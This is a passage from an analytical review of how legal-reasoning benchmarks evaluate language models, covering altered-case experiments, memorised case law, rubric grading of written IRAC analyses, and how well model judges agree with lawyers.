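The issue scores barely differ between versions. A model that reasons would produce that result, since neither change affects which grounds are in dispute, but so would a program that searches for section numbers, because the numbers appear in all three versions. o3 got about 9,200 cases right on each version, but they may not have been the same cases.

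On the rule task, Claude's exact match rises from 49% to 78% when both sides' arguments are combined in one text, and falls to 20% when the patent's claims are included. Jang and colleagues think the claims add noise and drown out the arguments. The drop is a failure because the claims have little to do with which procedural regulation the Board cites, so including them should not change the answer.

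The faulty labels could also explain these score changes. "Others" alone is the complete answer in at least 11,200 appeals. With the claims added, GPT-4o's exact match was 0.35%, so it gave that answer in at most 54 of them and must have switched to naming regulations in nearly all the rest. If it named 41.50(a), the sensible choice under the prompt's own definition, it was following the instructions better even as its score collapsed. The reverse may have happened with Claude in the merged version. Its exact match jumped, but its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.240 to 0.213, as it would if Claude had started answering "Others" more often.

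Adding the claims to the input did not improve accuracy on fine outcomes, even though the claims define what has to be non-obvious and so ought to matter most for the outcome. Accuracy went from 0.592 to 0.588 for o3, from 0.566 to 0.562 for Claude, and from 0.492 to 0.380 for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the input still lacks the text of the earlier patents, which leaves a model little to compare the claims with.

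None of the three versions changes a fact that should change the answer, so they can only catch a model that changes its answer when it shouldn't. Two simple additions would help. The first deletes the section numbers and leaves the arguments, which shouldn't affect a model that understands the dispute. The second replaces a clarity argument with one about novelty, which should move the answer from §112 to §102.

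### Comparing cases under fixed rules

Zhang and colleagues use a program to compute the right answer after each change. They describe trade secret cases as lists of standard facts, each favouring one side, such as "plaintiff adopted no security measures". The prompt includes a chart showing which legal concerns each fact supports, and how strongly. A generator makes up pairs of cases with four facts each.

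In one worked example, a company sues a former employee for taking its secrets. The company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. In the precedent, another company without security measures lost. The employee's knowledge is a distinction, a difference that makes the precedent a worse guide. The plaintiff can emphasise it if no other fact in the precedent shows that the defendant there was on notice. The defendant can downplay it if some other fact in the precedent does show this. A distinction is significant if the plaintiff can emphasise it and the defendant can't downplay it. The same rules apply with the sides reversed.

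Each of the three tasks has 253 items. In the surface task, the model lists the distinctions, and all six models scored 100%. In the middle task, the model judges one distinction. In the integrated task, the model must find every significant distinction in the pair and gets credit only for the complete correct set.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones | Expected from four independent judgments |
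|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 78.7% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 30.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The last column is this reference's own calculation. It raises the middle score to the fourth power, assuming four distinctions per pair, as in an item that Zhang and colleagues analyse in detail. On this assumption, most of Qwen's drop on the integrated task comes from small errors compounding, because every part has to be right. GPT-5's drop is much larger than the calculation predicts. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two cases with four facts each can have, it should have scored about 52%. Either it applied rules less carefully when it had several distinctions to handle, or the integrated items were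 harder. If the first explanation is right, GPT-5 fails the consistency part of the test.

In one error, gpt-oss-120b called a distinction significant because it missed another fact in the precedent that supported the same issue by a different route through the chart. A person could easily make that mistake without pencil and paper. Zhang and colleagues also report that models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. In the middle task, GPT-5 used about 4,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on wrong answers and 3,100 on right ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such pattern. Harder items would explain the difference, since they take longer and are more often answered wrong.

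These models all date from 2025, and their makers have replaced most of them. The large gap between Qwen's thinking and non-thinking versions suggests that the score depends heavily on how much a model reasons before answering. Newer models may do far better.

### Rules that a model can't have memorised

Changing the statute tests whether a model applies the rule it is given or recalls the usual answers to such questions. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested GPT-3 on SARA, a set of questions about US federal tax law, and on simple statutes written for the study. GPT-3 beat the best earlier results on SARA, but it had imperfect knowledge of the real statutes and did poorly even on straightforward questions about the invented ones. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

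Later models are much better at SARA itself. In Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), *Solving Versus Verifying*, four of six models came within 10% of the correct tax on 89% to 97% of the cases. Some of this improvement may come from memorization. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that recent models do well on legal tests partly because they have seen them before. It uses multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick the option that matches the original SARA data, and it also introduces a new synthetic test set with the same kind of legal structure.

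Models still struggle with real statutes when the cases are hard and the answer has to be exact. Dou and colleagues kept 35 especially difficult SARA calculations and required an answer within one dollar. o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, plus or minus about 16 points. They also had models either answer directly or write a program that computed the answer, with or without solved examples in the prompt. With examples, o3's score on airline baggage fees rose from 18.5% to 90.8%, while its score on the tax calculations fell from 44.4% to 15.2%. The rules and facts were the same in both conditions, and a program that didn't run counted as a wrong answer, so these swings reflect program-writing more than legal reasoning.

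### Facts that contradict each other

Sadowski and Chudziak started with 91 tax cases and made two sets of flawed versions. In 78 versions, a necessary number was missing. In another 108, based on 59 of the same cases, an added sentence contradicted a stated fact. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately in 2017, and the added sentence has them filing jointly that year. The model could return an amount, or "null" if the facts didn't determine one.

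| Model | Correct on undamaged cases | Gave the undamaged answer despite the contradiction | Spotted the contradiction when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

When a number was missing, these four models almost never gave the original answer. Three usually returned "null", but Qwen did so in only 27% of cases and often answered $0. When the input included an added contradictory sentence, GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621, as if the sentence were not there.

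That looks like a model applying a familiar calculation without detecting that a decisive fact is in doubt. But the last column shows that the same models caught most of the contradictions when a separate prompt asked them only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent. GPT-5 mini even identified the conflict between joint and separate filing, which it didn't report while solving the problem. The answer format may partly explain this, since a model that had detected the conflict and picked one version had nowhere to explain its choice.

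The models detected 95% to 97% of the conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those in which a taxpayer with a child was said to have no dependents. A taxpayer can have a child and no dependents, because a child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests of age and support. A reasoner should therefore be slower to call this a contradiction, as the models were.

Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two prompts, so that the system gave no answer if the check found a conflict. With this change, all six models declined to answer 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and none lost more than about five points of accuracy on the undamaged ones. If one extra prompt recovers the ability to detect contradictions, a low score when a model is only asked to solve the case isn't evidence that it lacks that ability.

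### Law that is out of date, or only looks it

Lawyers have to notice when a rule has lapsed. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues used language models to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU legal acts in which one repeals, extends, corrects or otherwise affects the other. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. They tested each model without documents, with the correct documents, and with altered documents.

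| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

On questions about outright repeal, Gemini scored 98.8% with the correct documents and 7.1% with the altered ones, even though the prompt allowed the models to discount context that seemed misleading. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely on anything that looks authoritative, and that larger models do so more.

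The altered documents are not simply superseded law, because a language model rewrote them to lead the reader to a wrong option without stating it. It changed dates, scope or the relationship between the acts, or added distracting information. The answer key still follows the real law, so a lawyer given a regulation with a false repeal date would probably get the answer wrong too, unless she happened to remember the real date. By the test at the start of this section, a reasoner changes its answer when the text of the rule changes. The low scores are therefore partly evidence that the models read the documents closely, which would also explain why Llama, the weakest reader in the table, was misled least.

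The best counterargument is that the models could often answer correctly on their own. Gemini got 70.5% right without any documents, so in many cases it abandoned a correct answer. It did much the same on medical questions, where its score fell from 86.9% to 18.8%, so the weakness isn't specific to law. A fairer test of superseded law would give the model a real repealed act and the real act that repealed it.

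Molfetta and colleagues also removed the questions from a set of ordinary law exams and showed the models only the answer options. Gemini averaged 65.4%, compared with 87.3% when it could read the questions. It may have picked up on how test-writers word correct answers, or seen the exams in training. Some lists may also contain only one true statement of law, and choosing it would take legal knowledge. None of these explanations involves applying a rule to the facts in the question.

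### Typing errors and beautiful scenery

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks measure a best case, because experts have already put the facts in order and removed what doesn't matter. To imitate how people write without a lawyer, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, and put a typo in every fourth, third or second word. In other versions, they added 10 or 30 sentences of scenic description on each side of the question, or two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

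The three models tested, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, generally did worse, and their ranking changed. More errors didn't always mean lower scores. All three models are small and already outdated. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the changes in ranking could easily be chance.

Scenery has no legal weight, so it should not change the answer, and a drop in score there is a clear failure. Drops caused by typing errors are harder to interpret. In Lou and Shin's example, "select all statements that do not apply" becomes "select ll statements taht do nt apply". A reader who misses the damaged "not" answers the opposite question. With one error in every two words, a lower score may come from lost information rather than poor legal reasoning. A better test would leave words like "not", names and numbers intact.

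### A hundred appeals with the full patent texts

In *The Patent Lottery*, the PILOT-Bench team gave its 14 simulated examiners more than summaries. Each of the 100 files contained the complete application, averaging about 19 claims and 57,000 characters of description, and the patents the real examiner had cited. The simulated examiners' rejection rates still hardly depended on the Board's decisions, and Jang and colleagues looked at where the disagreement came from.

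The examiners disagreed mostly because each one's prompt included a different strictness setting between 0 and 1. In all 37 cases that the Board had reversed, the examiners who still rejected the application were stricter on average than those who didn't. Raising only the strictness from 0.50 to 0.85 cut the share of favourable decisions from 41.6% to 8.0%. Jang and colleagues don't present the direction of this effect as a finding, because the prompt told strict examiners to resolve doubts by rejecting.

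Jang and colleagues argue that the lenient and strict examiners both give legitimate readings of a flexible standard. In one reversed appeal, the lenient examiner allowed the application because the prior art didn't teach the invention, which was also the Board's reason. The strict one rejected it as an obvious extension, as the real examiner had. Jang and colleagues may be right, in which case a wrong prediction isn't always a legal error. But a correct prediction can then depend on the strict or lenient setting rather than on the file.

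Two smaller experiments are better tests. In one, Jang and colleagues added text to the prompt saying that supervisors sign off on allowances and auditors record missed rejections as permanent defects. Checks on an examiner's work don't make an invention more obvious, yet on 50 cases, the four moderate types of examiner made favourable decisions 13 to 21 percentage points less often. Real examiners might well react the same way, but the added text was legally irrelevant.

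The other experiment used 14 nearly identical examiners with neutral settings on ten cases. They were not unanimous on any case, though in three only one examiner dissented. They voted to reject in 53 of 70 decisions (76%) when the Board had affirmed the rejection and in 58 of 70 (83%) when it had reversed it. Ten cases are too few to show that the model does worse than chance, but the votes show no sign that it was tracking what persuaded the Board.

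The full files also show how much a summary helps with finding the issue. In 29 of the 100 cases, the Board's decision involved §101, on patent eligibility, but the simulated examiners raised §101 in only one of them. The only case in which no examiner agreed with the Board was a business method that the Board had found ineligible under §101. Jang and colleagues attribute this to their set-up, which has separate steps for novelty, obviousness and description but none for eligibility. Still, PILOT-Bench's models read a summary in which the examiner has usually named the section, while these simulated examiners had to identify it themselves. Qwen3-235B dates from 2025. Five other models, tested on half the cases, ranked the same examiners as strictest and most lenient.

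### The same question twice

An experimenter who changes one detail and sees a different answer needs to know how often the answer would have changed anyway. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 questions based on real cases, each with facts, arguments for both parties and the question of who should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each received identical questions several times, with the randomness setting at zero. All three sometimes picked one party and sometimes the other. These models have all since been replaced, but Sadowski and Chudziak found inconsistency in newer ones too. Their four accurate models gave conflicting answers across three runs on 3% to 14% of the undamaged tax cases.

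*Caveat Lector* (2024) partly defends models that answer the same legal question differently. Identical questions should get identical answers, but some legal questions allow more than one sound approach, so two different answers may both be viable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions, and a judge might also decide a close case differently on another day. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) likewise finds models unstable on questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words, which can be close calls. The defence doesn't apply to tax calculations, which have one right answer. Even when a case is close, a model that identifies it as close is more useful than one that confidently picks a different winner each time.

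Stability doesn't show reasoning, either, since a script that always answers "Affirmed" is perfectly stable. Repeat runs measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, which gives the other experiments a baseline. If 10% of the answers change when the file stays the same, a 10% change after the mug turns green is no evidence that the color mattered. In PILOT-Bench, running the default version twice would help separate real differences between the three versions from run-to-run variation.

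### Remembered cases

A model may also get a case right because the decision was in its training data. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) calls this overlap between training and test data "contamination" and gives an example from programming. GPT-4 solved most problems from the contest site Codeforces that were published before its training cutoff and failed on newer ones.

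In law, the best-studied example is CaseHOLD, a test built from published US opinions. The model reads a passage that cites a case and picks that case's holding, the point of law it stands for, from five options. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) introduced a check for memorised names, in which a language model replaces the case names and citations in each passage with invented ones and leaves the legal content unchanged. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which repeated the test with newer models, reports that GPT-4o's score fell on the rewritten passages.

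*Commit or Abstain?* also ran the reverse test, showing the models only the citation. Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, and pplx-decider, one of the specialised decision models in the study, 71.2%, where guessing would give 20%. So the models have memorised a large part of this case law. But the decision models lost only 0.5 to 2.2 points when the names and citations were fictitious, so they apparently don't need that knowledge to answer. However, the rewritten passages keep the reasoning of the original opinion, so a model might still recognise a passage by its argument.

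*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used recent judgments because its authors had found that models memorise older human rights cases too, especially famous ones.

Both CaseHOLD checks would work on PILOT-Bench. A researcher could give a model only the application number and the inventor's name and ask how the appeal ended. If the model did much better than always answering "Affirmed", it would have to be drawing on memorized decisions. Most ex parte appeals are obscure, so it may well have memorized few of them. The Board also keeps deciding new appeals, and a model can't have memorized decisions issued after its training ended. Comparing its scores on appeals decided before and after that point, allowing for changes in the affirmance rate, would show how much memorization raises its scores.

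## Grading written analysis: evidence on the application step and on real cases

Altered cases show whether a model's answer depends on the right facts, but the answer is usually still a label. Testing whether a model can explain why a mug designer would look at baby bottles requires grading its written explanation. LegalBench includes hand-graded explanations from three models on short problems. Later studies use longer problems and often use another model to grade the answers.

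### Early tests on student problems

In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 50 problems of the kind law students practise on. Thirty concerned whether a child counts as dependent under an Australian statute, and 20 came from Malaysian contract law. Law students wrote a full IRAC analysis of each problem as a reference.

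In one problem, Anna owes Bob 10,000 ringgit. Her father offers Bob 2,500 if Bob forgives the rest, and Bob agrees but later changes his mind. ChatGPT had to say whether Bob can still demand the whole debt. Its average F1 was 0.49 across the two sets and the SARA tax questions when it answered such questions in one word.

Kang and colleagues then had ChatGPT explain its answers, and law students graded 40 of the explanations. They agreed that 37 were fluent, two reasoned correctly and consistently, and one cited the right statutes and cases. In its answer about Anna's debts, ChatGPT wrote that Bob might be able to change his mind, depending on the circumstances. It mentioned consideration, the requirement that each side give something in return for a promise, but the grader noted that it never applied the idea to the facts. LegalBench's graders would have marked that answer as lacking analysis.

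In another experiment, Kang and colleagues pasted parts of the students' reasoning into the prompt. ChatGPT's F1 rose from 0.10 with none of the reasoning to 0.89 with everything except the final answer. The 0.10 is doubtful, because ChatGPT scored 0.00 on the Australian problems in this experiment but 0.67 on them in the one-word test. Some improvement was also inevitable, since the last step before a conclusion nearly states it. Still, the result suggests that ChatGPT could draw the conclusion once someone else had done the application.

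The follow-up by Kang, Qu and colleagues (2024), *Bridging Law and Data*, found similar results. Their dataset, LEGALSEMI, has 54 scenarios about whether a contract exists under Malaysian law, which law students and junior lawyers broke down into 243 issues. This time, the four models tested had to find the issues themselves. Their F1 for naming the relevant sections of the Contracts Act was below 3%, while a simple search engine that used the scenario's legal concepts reached 16.3%. When the prompt included the reference application, GPT-3.5's score for conclusions rose by 71%.

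Newer models have long since replaced all the ones tested in these studies. The studies are still useful as a warning about how long written analyses can take, since one LEGALSEMI analysis took about three hours to write.

### Counting an expert's steps

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSLR, a benchmark built from the reasoning in official decisions. It uses 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading, issued by the securities regulator, the supreme court and the national prosecution office. Legal experts designed a template that follows a case from the creation of the inside information to the penalty. DeepSeek-V3 filled in the template for each document, and people checked every entry.

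The tested model reads a description of the case and writes an analysis. Its main score is

IRAC Recall = (1/N) × Σ (Oᵢ / Rᵢ)

where N is the number of cases, Rᵢ is the number of entries in the reference for case i, and Oᵢ is the number of those that the model's analysis matches. Names, dates and sums must match exactly. For longer descriptions, a program turns both texts into lists of numbers and counts a match if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, is at least 0.6.

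One of the cases is about Qu, an official at a company in Shenzhen. He attended a meeting and reviewed documents about a confidential plan for two factory buildings. On 11 December 2007 he bought 83,700 shares in the company that owned them. The plan became public a week later, and he sold the shares in March. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 concluded that this was insider trading. Suppose that the reference fills all 25 fields on the published scoring list and agrees with the case description. A generous count of DeepSeek-R1's analysis then gives the following:

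| Fields | In the reference | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qu's name, gender, birth year and job, and the name of the stock | 5 | 4 |
| Dates when the information arose and became public, and of the first and last trades | 4 | 3 |
| Value of the shares, illegal gain, confiscation and fine | 5 | 0 |
| What the information was, how Qu learned of it, what he did and which laws apply | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 18 |

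The IRAC Recall for this case is 18/25 = 0.72. Seven of the 18 matches are facts that a model can copy from the description. Probably no reader could have calculated the five sums, because computing the gain would require stock exchange data, according to DeepSeek-R1's second analysis of the same case.

The score also doesn't measure how the entries connect. The legal point in Qu's case is that he knew of the plan before he bought, and an analysis that listed the same 18 entries without making that argument would still get 0.72. Adding wrong entries doesn't lower the score, just as a model that names all five sections in PILOT-Bench has perfect recall. An analyst who reached the same result through different but sound reasoning could lose marks, and Kang and colleagues found that the same scenario often supports several plausible analyses.

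DeepSeek-R1's second analysis shows the effect of these gaps. Its prompt listed the experts' steps, and the analysis included a date missing from the first one, 27 March 2007, when the information arose, so it would match one more field. But it also judged a 2007 trade under the 2019 version of the securities law, and the legal experts thought it clearly worse than the first. IRAC Recall would register that error only if the wrong article number pushed the similarity below 0.6, and "Article 80 of the Securities Law" is worded almost the same as "Article 75 of the Securities Law".

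Yu and colleagues supplemented the metric with a model judge that graded each analysis A, B or C. The two measures rise together across the 19 models but rank the top models differently. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best IRAC Recall, 72.5%, and a judge's score of 69.7. DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 65.8% and the highest judge's score, 94.8. The paper names DeepSeek-R1 as the judge in one place and DeepSeek-V3 in another. In either case, DeepSeek developed both the judge and the model it scored highest.

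### Correct outcomes and sound reasons

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tests whether good reasons accompany correct outcomes. It uses 30 recent European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression and reports results for 22. GPT-5.4, since overtaken by newer OpenAI models, read the court's account of the facts and the national law, about 5,000 words per case. It then wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation.

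Under the court's four-step test, the judges ask whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared each step of GPT-5.4's assessment with the court's own and rated how complete it was from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Correct outcomes | Completeness of the reasoning |
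|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the steps | 82% | 3.95 |
| Steps written out by a legal expert | 77% | 4.45 |
| Steps the model worked out from the court's official guide | 77% | 4.22 |
| Always "violation" | 77% | n/a |

The expert's steps produced the most complete reasoning but did not improve accuracy. The prompt with the weakest reasoning had the highest accuracy, so a reader comparing accuracy alone would have chosen it. However, the difference between 82% and 77% is only one correct answer on 22 cases. Completeness averaged 4.27 for assessments that ended in a correct prediction and 4.20 for those that ended in a wrong one, but with 60 graded assessments of 22 cases, a modest link between completeness and accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

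The study calls the reasoning shallow, although a score above 4 suggests it is good. That judgment depends more on close reading than on the students' scores. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, prison authorities had withheld printouts sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed this. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly suggested it was unlawful, but then moved on to the next step. A lawyer who believed the interference was unlawful would have found a violation and stopped. The error is partly due to the input, which left out the parties' submissions.

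GPT-5.4's error on necessity is harder to excuse. The court distinguished printouts from published books because staff cannot reasonably check stacks of photocopies for hidden messages, and GPT-5.4 missed this. Seeing the distinction requires some sense of how a prison runs, which no statement of the rule provides, much as the mug appeal requires some sense of how designers look for ideas. The students also found the largest shortcomings in the necessity step.

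### Scores by step on lawyers' files

*PLawBench* (2026) criticises IRAC-style tests, including PILOT-Bench, for modelling legal reasoning in too little depth. It instead grades written answers with rubrics, which list the specific points a grader looks for. The rubrics contain about 12,500 such points for 850 questions on legal consultation, case analysis and drafting.

micro1's *LegalReasonBench* sorts the points of its rubrics by IRAC step. Practising lawyers built 50 matters from pleadings, court orders, depositions and exhibits, with a median of 116 pages each. The model receives two to five assignments per matter, mostly legal memoranda and court briefs. The rubrics contain 2,236 criteria, some of which deduct points for errors. Three models assigned each criterion to a step, and a panel of three other models decides whether an answer meets it. These are the shares of available points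 that eight models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and OpenAI earned:

| Model | Issue | Rule | Application | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.2% | 56.6% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.6% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.9% | 45.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 63.6% | 51.1% | 44.4% | 42.9% |
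| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.6% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 49.7% | 47.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |

Every model scores highest on issues. The gap between issues and application is larger than chance would explain for six of the eight models, while the gap between issues and rules is larger than chance would explain for only four. Issue criteria carry 5% of the points, so the issue scores in the first column are the least precise.

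Part of the gap may come from the criteria themselves. A model can satisfy an issue criterion by naming the question, while an application criterion usually requires it to use the facts. Lawyers might show the same drop, but the leaderboard lists only models. The company that made the test, micro1, presents these scores as a guide for evaluating and further training models, and it may benefit commercially if leading models do badly.

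Reading the failures gives better evidence on the application step. In 28 matters the file contains the governing law and the model may not search for more, and in the other 22 it has to find the law online. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the rule correctly about 80% of the time when the law was in the file and about 40% when it wasn't. The two groups contain different cases, so the comparison isn't controlled. But an audit of 64 failures from the second group found that in most, the model never found the right authority. In a fifth, it found the authority and stated it correctly but misapplied it, an error that a test of rule knowledge alone would miss.

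One criminal matter asked how closely an appeals court should examine a trial judge's refusal to give the jury a certain instruction. Appeals courts often defer to trial judges on jury instructions, and models applied that familiar standard. The correct standard for this refusal was a fresh review, without deference, so the models lost 30 points. The file contained all the relevant case law, so the models had the right text when they made the mistake, as in the experiments with altered rules.

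The three highest-scoring models also make the most errors of this kind, triggering about one in four possible deductions, compared with one in eight for GPT-6 Astra. They write the longest answers too, which leaves more room for both correct and false points. A metric like IRAC Recall, which counts only the correct points, would overstate their lead. No model met every criterion on any matter, and only 9% of single assignments had no misses.

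### Why law professors preferred the AI answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favorable to the models. Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions about contract law and their own answers to them, then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written each one. When they compared AI answers with their colleagues' answers, they preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time. The models did about as well as the best professor. The judges flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to a student, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

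Blinding matters here because, in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students consistently rated documents as more correct when they were labeled as human-written. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers also matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so length doesn't explain the result.

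The results are compatible because professors chose the better of two answers, while a rubric scores an answer against everything the rubric's author wanted to see. Suppose a 20-point rubric for the mug appeal gives a model ten points and a hurried patent lawyer eight. The model wins the comparison with a score of 50%.

The tasks differ as well. The professors' questions were ones that students might ask after class. Nyarko says that many of them required applying the law to new situations, so the study doesn't only test rules. But the facts in a student's question fit on a page, and the student has already picked out the issue. A patent student might ask, for example, whether prior art has to come from the inventor's own field. Textbooks cover the law on that, and a good answer takes a few paragraphs. In a real appeal, someone has to notice that the question of field matters and find the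 pages that show what problem the mug and the baby bottle each address.

The two kinds of grader may also apply different standards. A professor choosing an answer for a student may prefer a clear explanation that omits a side issue, though the omission would lose points under a rubric. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having lawyers work on the LegalReasonBench matters under the same time limits and grading their work blind, with the same rubrics. If the lawyers scored 45%, a model's score of 50% would look impressive.

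### Whether models can grade legal analysis

Grading eight models on LegalReasonBench required decisions on about 45,000 positive criteria, with three judges deciding each one. Lawyers could not do this for every new model, so the value of such benchmarks depends on whether models can grade reliably.

The most detailed evidence comes from *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 models on law exam questions and on prompts based on real Chinese judgments. GPT-5.5 graded the answers to both sets, and people graded samples of them.

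| Study | Human grades used for comparison | Agreement with the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, issues | A ranking of six set-ups | Rank correlation 0.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Experts' A, B or C for 380 analyses | Same grade in 88% |
| Han and colleagues, exams | Reviewers' scores for 2,240 answers | Correlation 0.91 |
| Han and colleagues, real cases | Two lawyers' average for 280 answers | Correlation 0.31 |
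| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Three law students' average | Rank correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |

The first figure is weak support because a rank correlation of 0.8 across only six items could be chance. The second is stronger, but the 19 models in that test ranged from very poor to very good, which made them easy to tell apart. The third shows that a model can grade well when it has a reference answer to compare with.

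Of the last two results, the one from the human rights study is less bad for model judges. The student graders' agreement with each other was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance, mainly because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. By the standard formula, the average of three such graders has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23, so even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. The best judge's 0.33 is respectable against that limit.

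In LegalScope the two lawyers agreed much more, at 0.56 to 0.68 depending on the criterion. By the same formula, the limit on a judge's correlation with the lawyers is about 0.85 or higher, but GPT-5.5 reached only 0.31. This is the best evidence that model judges fall short on open-ended case analysis, although the lawyers graded only ten prompts. Averaging the scores for all of a model's answers before comparing raises the correlation to 0.70, so the judge is more useful for ranking models than for grading individual answers.

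LegalScope also shows how much scores depend on the wording of the rubric. Han and colleagues graded the same 200 answers with three versions of the rubric. The average score was 76.8 with the first, 56.3 with a stricter one and 71.3 with the final one, which they had adjusted in light of a lawyer's average of 75.5. A score of 50% on another benchmark might therefore have been 65% with a differently worded rubric.

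Agreement among model judges is a poor substitute for checking them against lawyers. micro1 reports that its three judges were unanimous on about 78% of criteria, and that each one agreed with the panel's verdict more than 90% of the time. The second figure follows from the first, because a judge always agrees with a unanimous panel and is in the majority in two-thirds of split votes on average, which gives 0.78 + 0.22 × 2/3 = 0.93. In the human rights study, the three judges agreed with each other at 0.41, far more than the students did, but still tracked the students only weakly. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes in assessing legal arguments.

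Model judges may also favour models from their own family. In LegalScope, the GPT-5.5 judge gave the highest case scores, 92.8 and 91.0, to the two versions of GPT-5.5. The lawyers gave them 77.9 and 79.6 and placed several other models above them. The lawyers saw only a small sample of the prompts, so this bias is a suspicion. On the LegalReasonBench panel, the Gemini judge was the strictest with every model, including Gemini.

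Nyarko and colleagues conclude that a model judge can reliably extend their own evaluation to new models. This is plausible for short answers to familiar questions, where researchers can check the judge against thousands of professors' choices. It doesn't follow that the same judge could grade a brief on a 116-page file.

### From exam questions to real cases

Han and colleagues wanted to know whether exam results predict performance on real cases. Their exam set has 861 questions, 603 of them from the United States, and their case set has 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese judgments. Each issue appears in two prompts, one asking the model to defend the court's view and the other to attack it, so guessing the outcome doesn't help. In the mug example, one prompt would ask the model to argue that a designer would look at baby bottles, and the other that she wouldn't.

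Across the 28 models, exam and case scores have a correlation of 0.82. This is limited evidence that exams work, because the models range from the small Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45.6 on the exams, to GPT-5.5, which scored 88.0, and almost any two tests would rank those two in the same order. In the per-model scores that Han and colleagues publish, leaving out Llama alone lowers the correlation to 0.72. Among the 14 models with the best exam scores, the group a law firm would be choosing from, it is 0.25.

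GPT-5.5's grading may partly explain the weak correlation. When the lawyers' case grades replace GPT-5.5's, the correlation across the same 14 models is 0.54. Fourteen models and ten prompts are too few to tell which correlation is more accurate. The exams and the cases also come from different legal systems and mostly different languages, so some of the mismatch may not be due to the exam format.

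On the case prompts, the models scored lowest on citing relevant legal authority, averaging 66.9. They averaged 72.6 on the validity of the argument and 79.3 on keeping to the assigned side and the given facts. The answers were fluent, but some relied on an irrelevant or overly broad rule, left out a condition such as fault or causation, or added facts. For example, when asked to defend a court's refusal to order a new expert appraisal, models described details of the first appraisal that weren't in the prompt. Exam questions tend to include every relevant fact, so there is less need to invent any.

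In LegalReasonBench, a model's score on the first assignment in a matter barely predicted its scores on later ones, even when the later work built on the first. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.24, and none was clearly different from zero. So a firm may learn from a benchmark average which model does better over hundreds of tasks and still have little idea how that model will do on a particular case.

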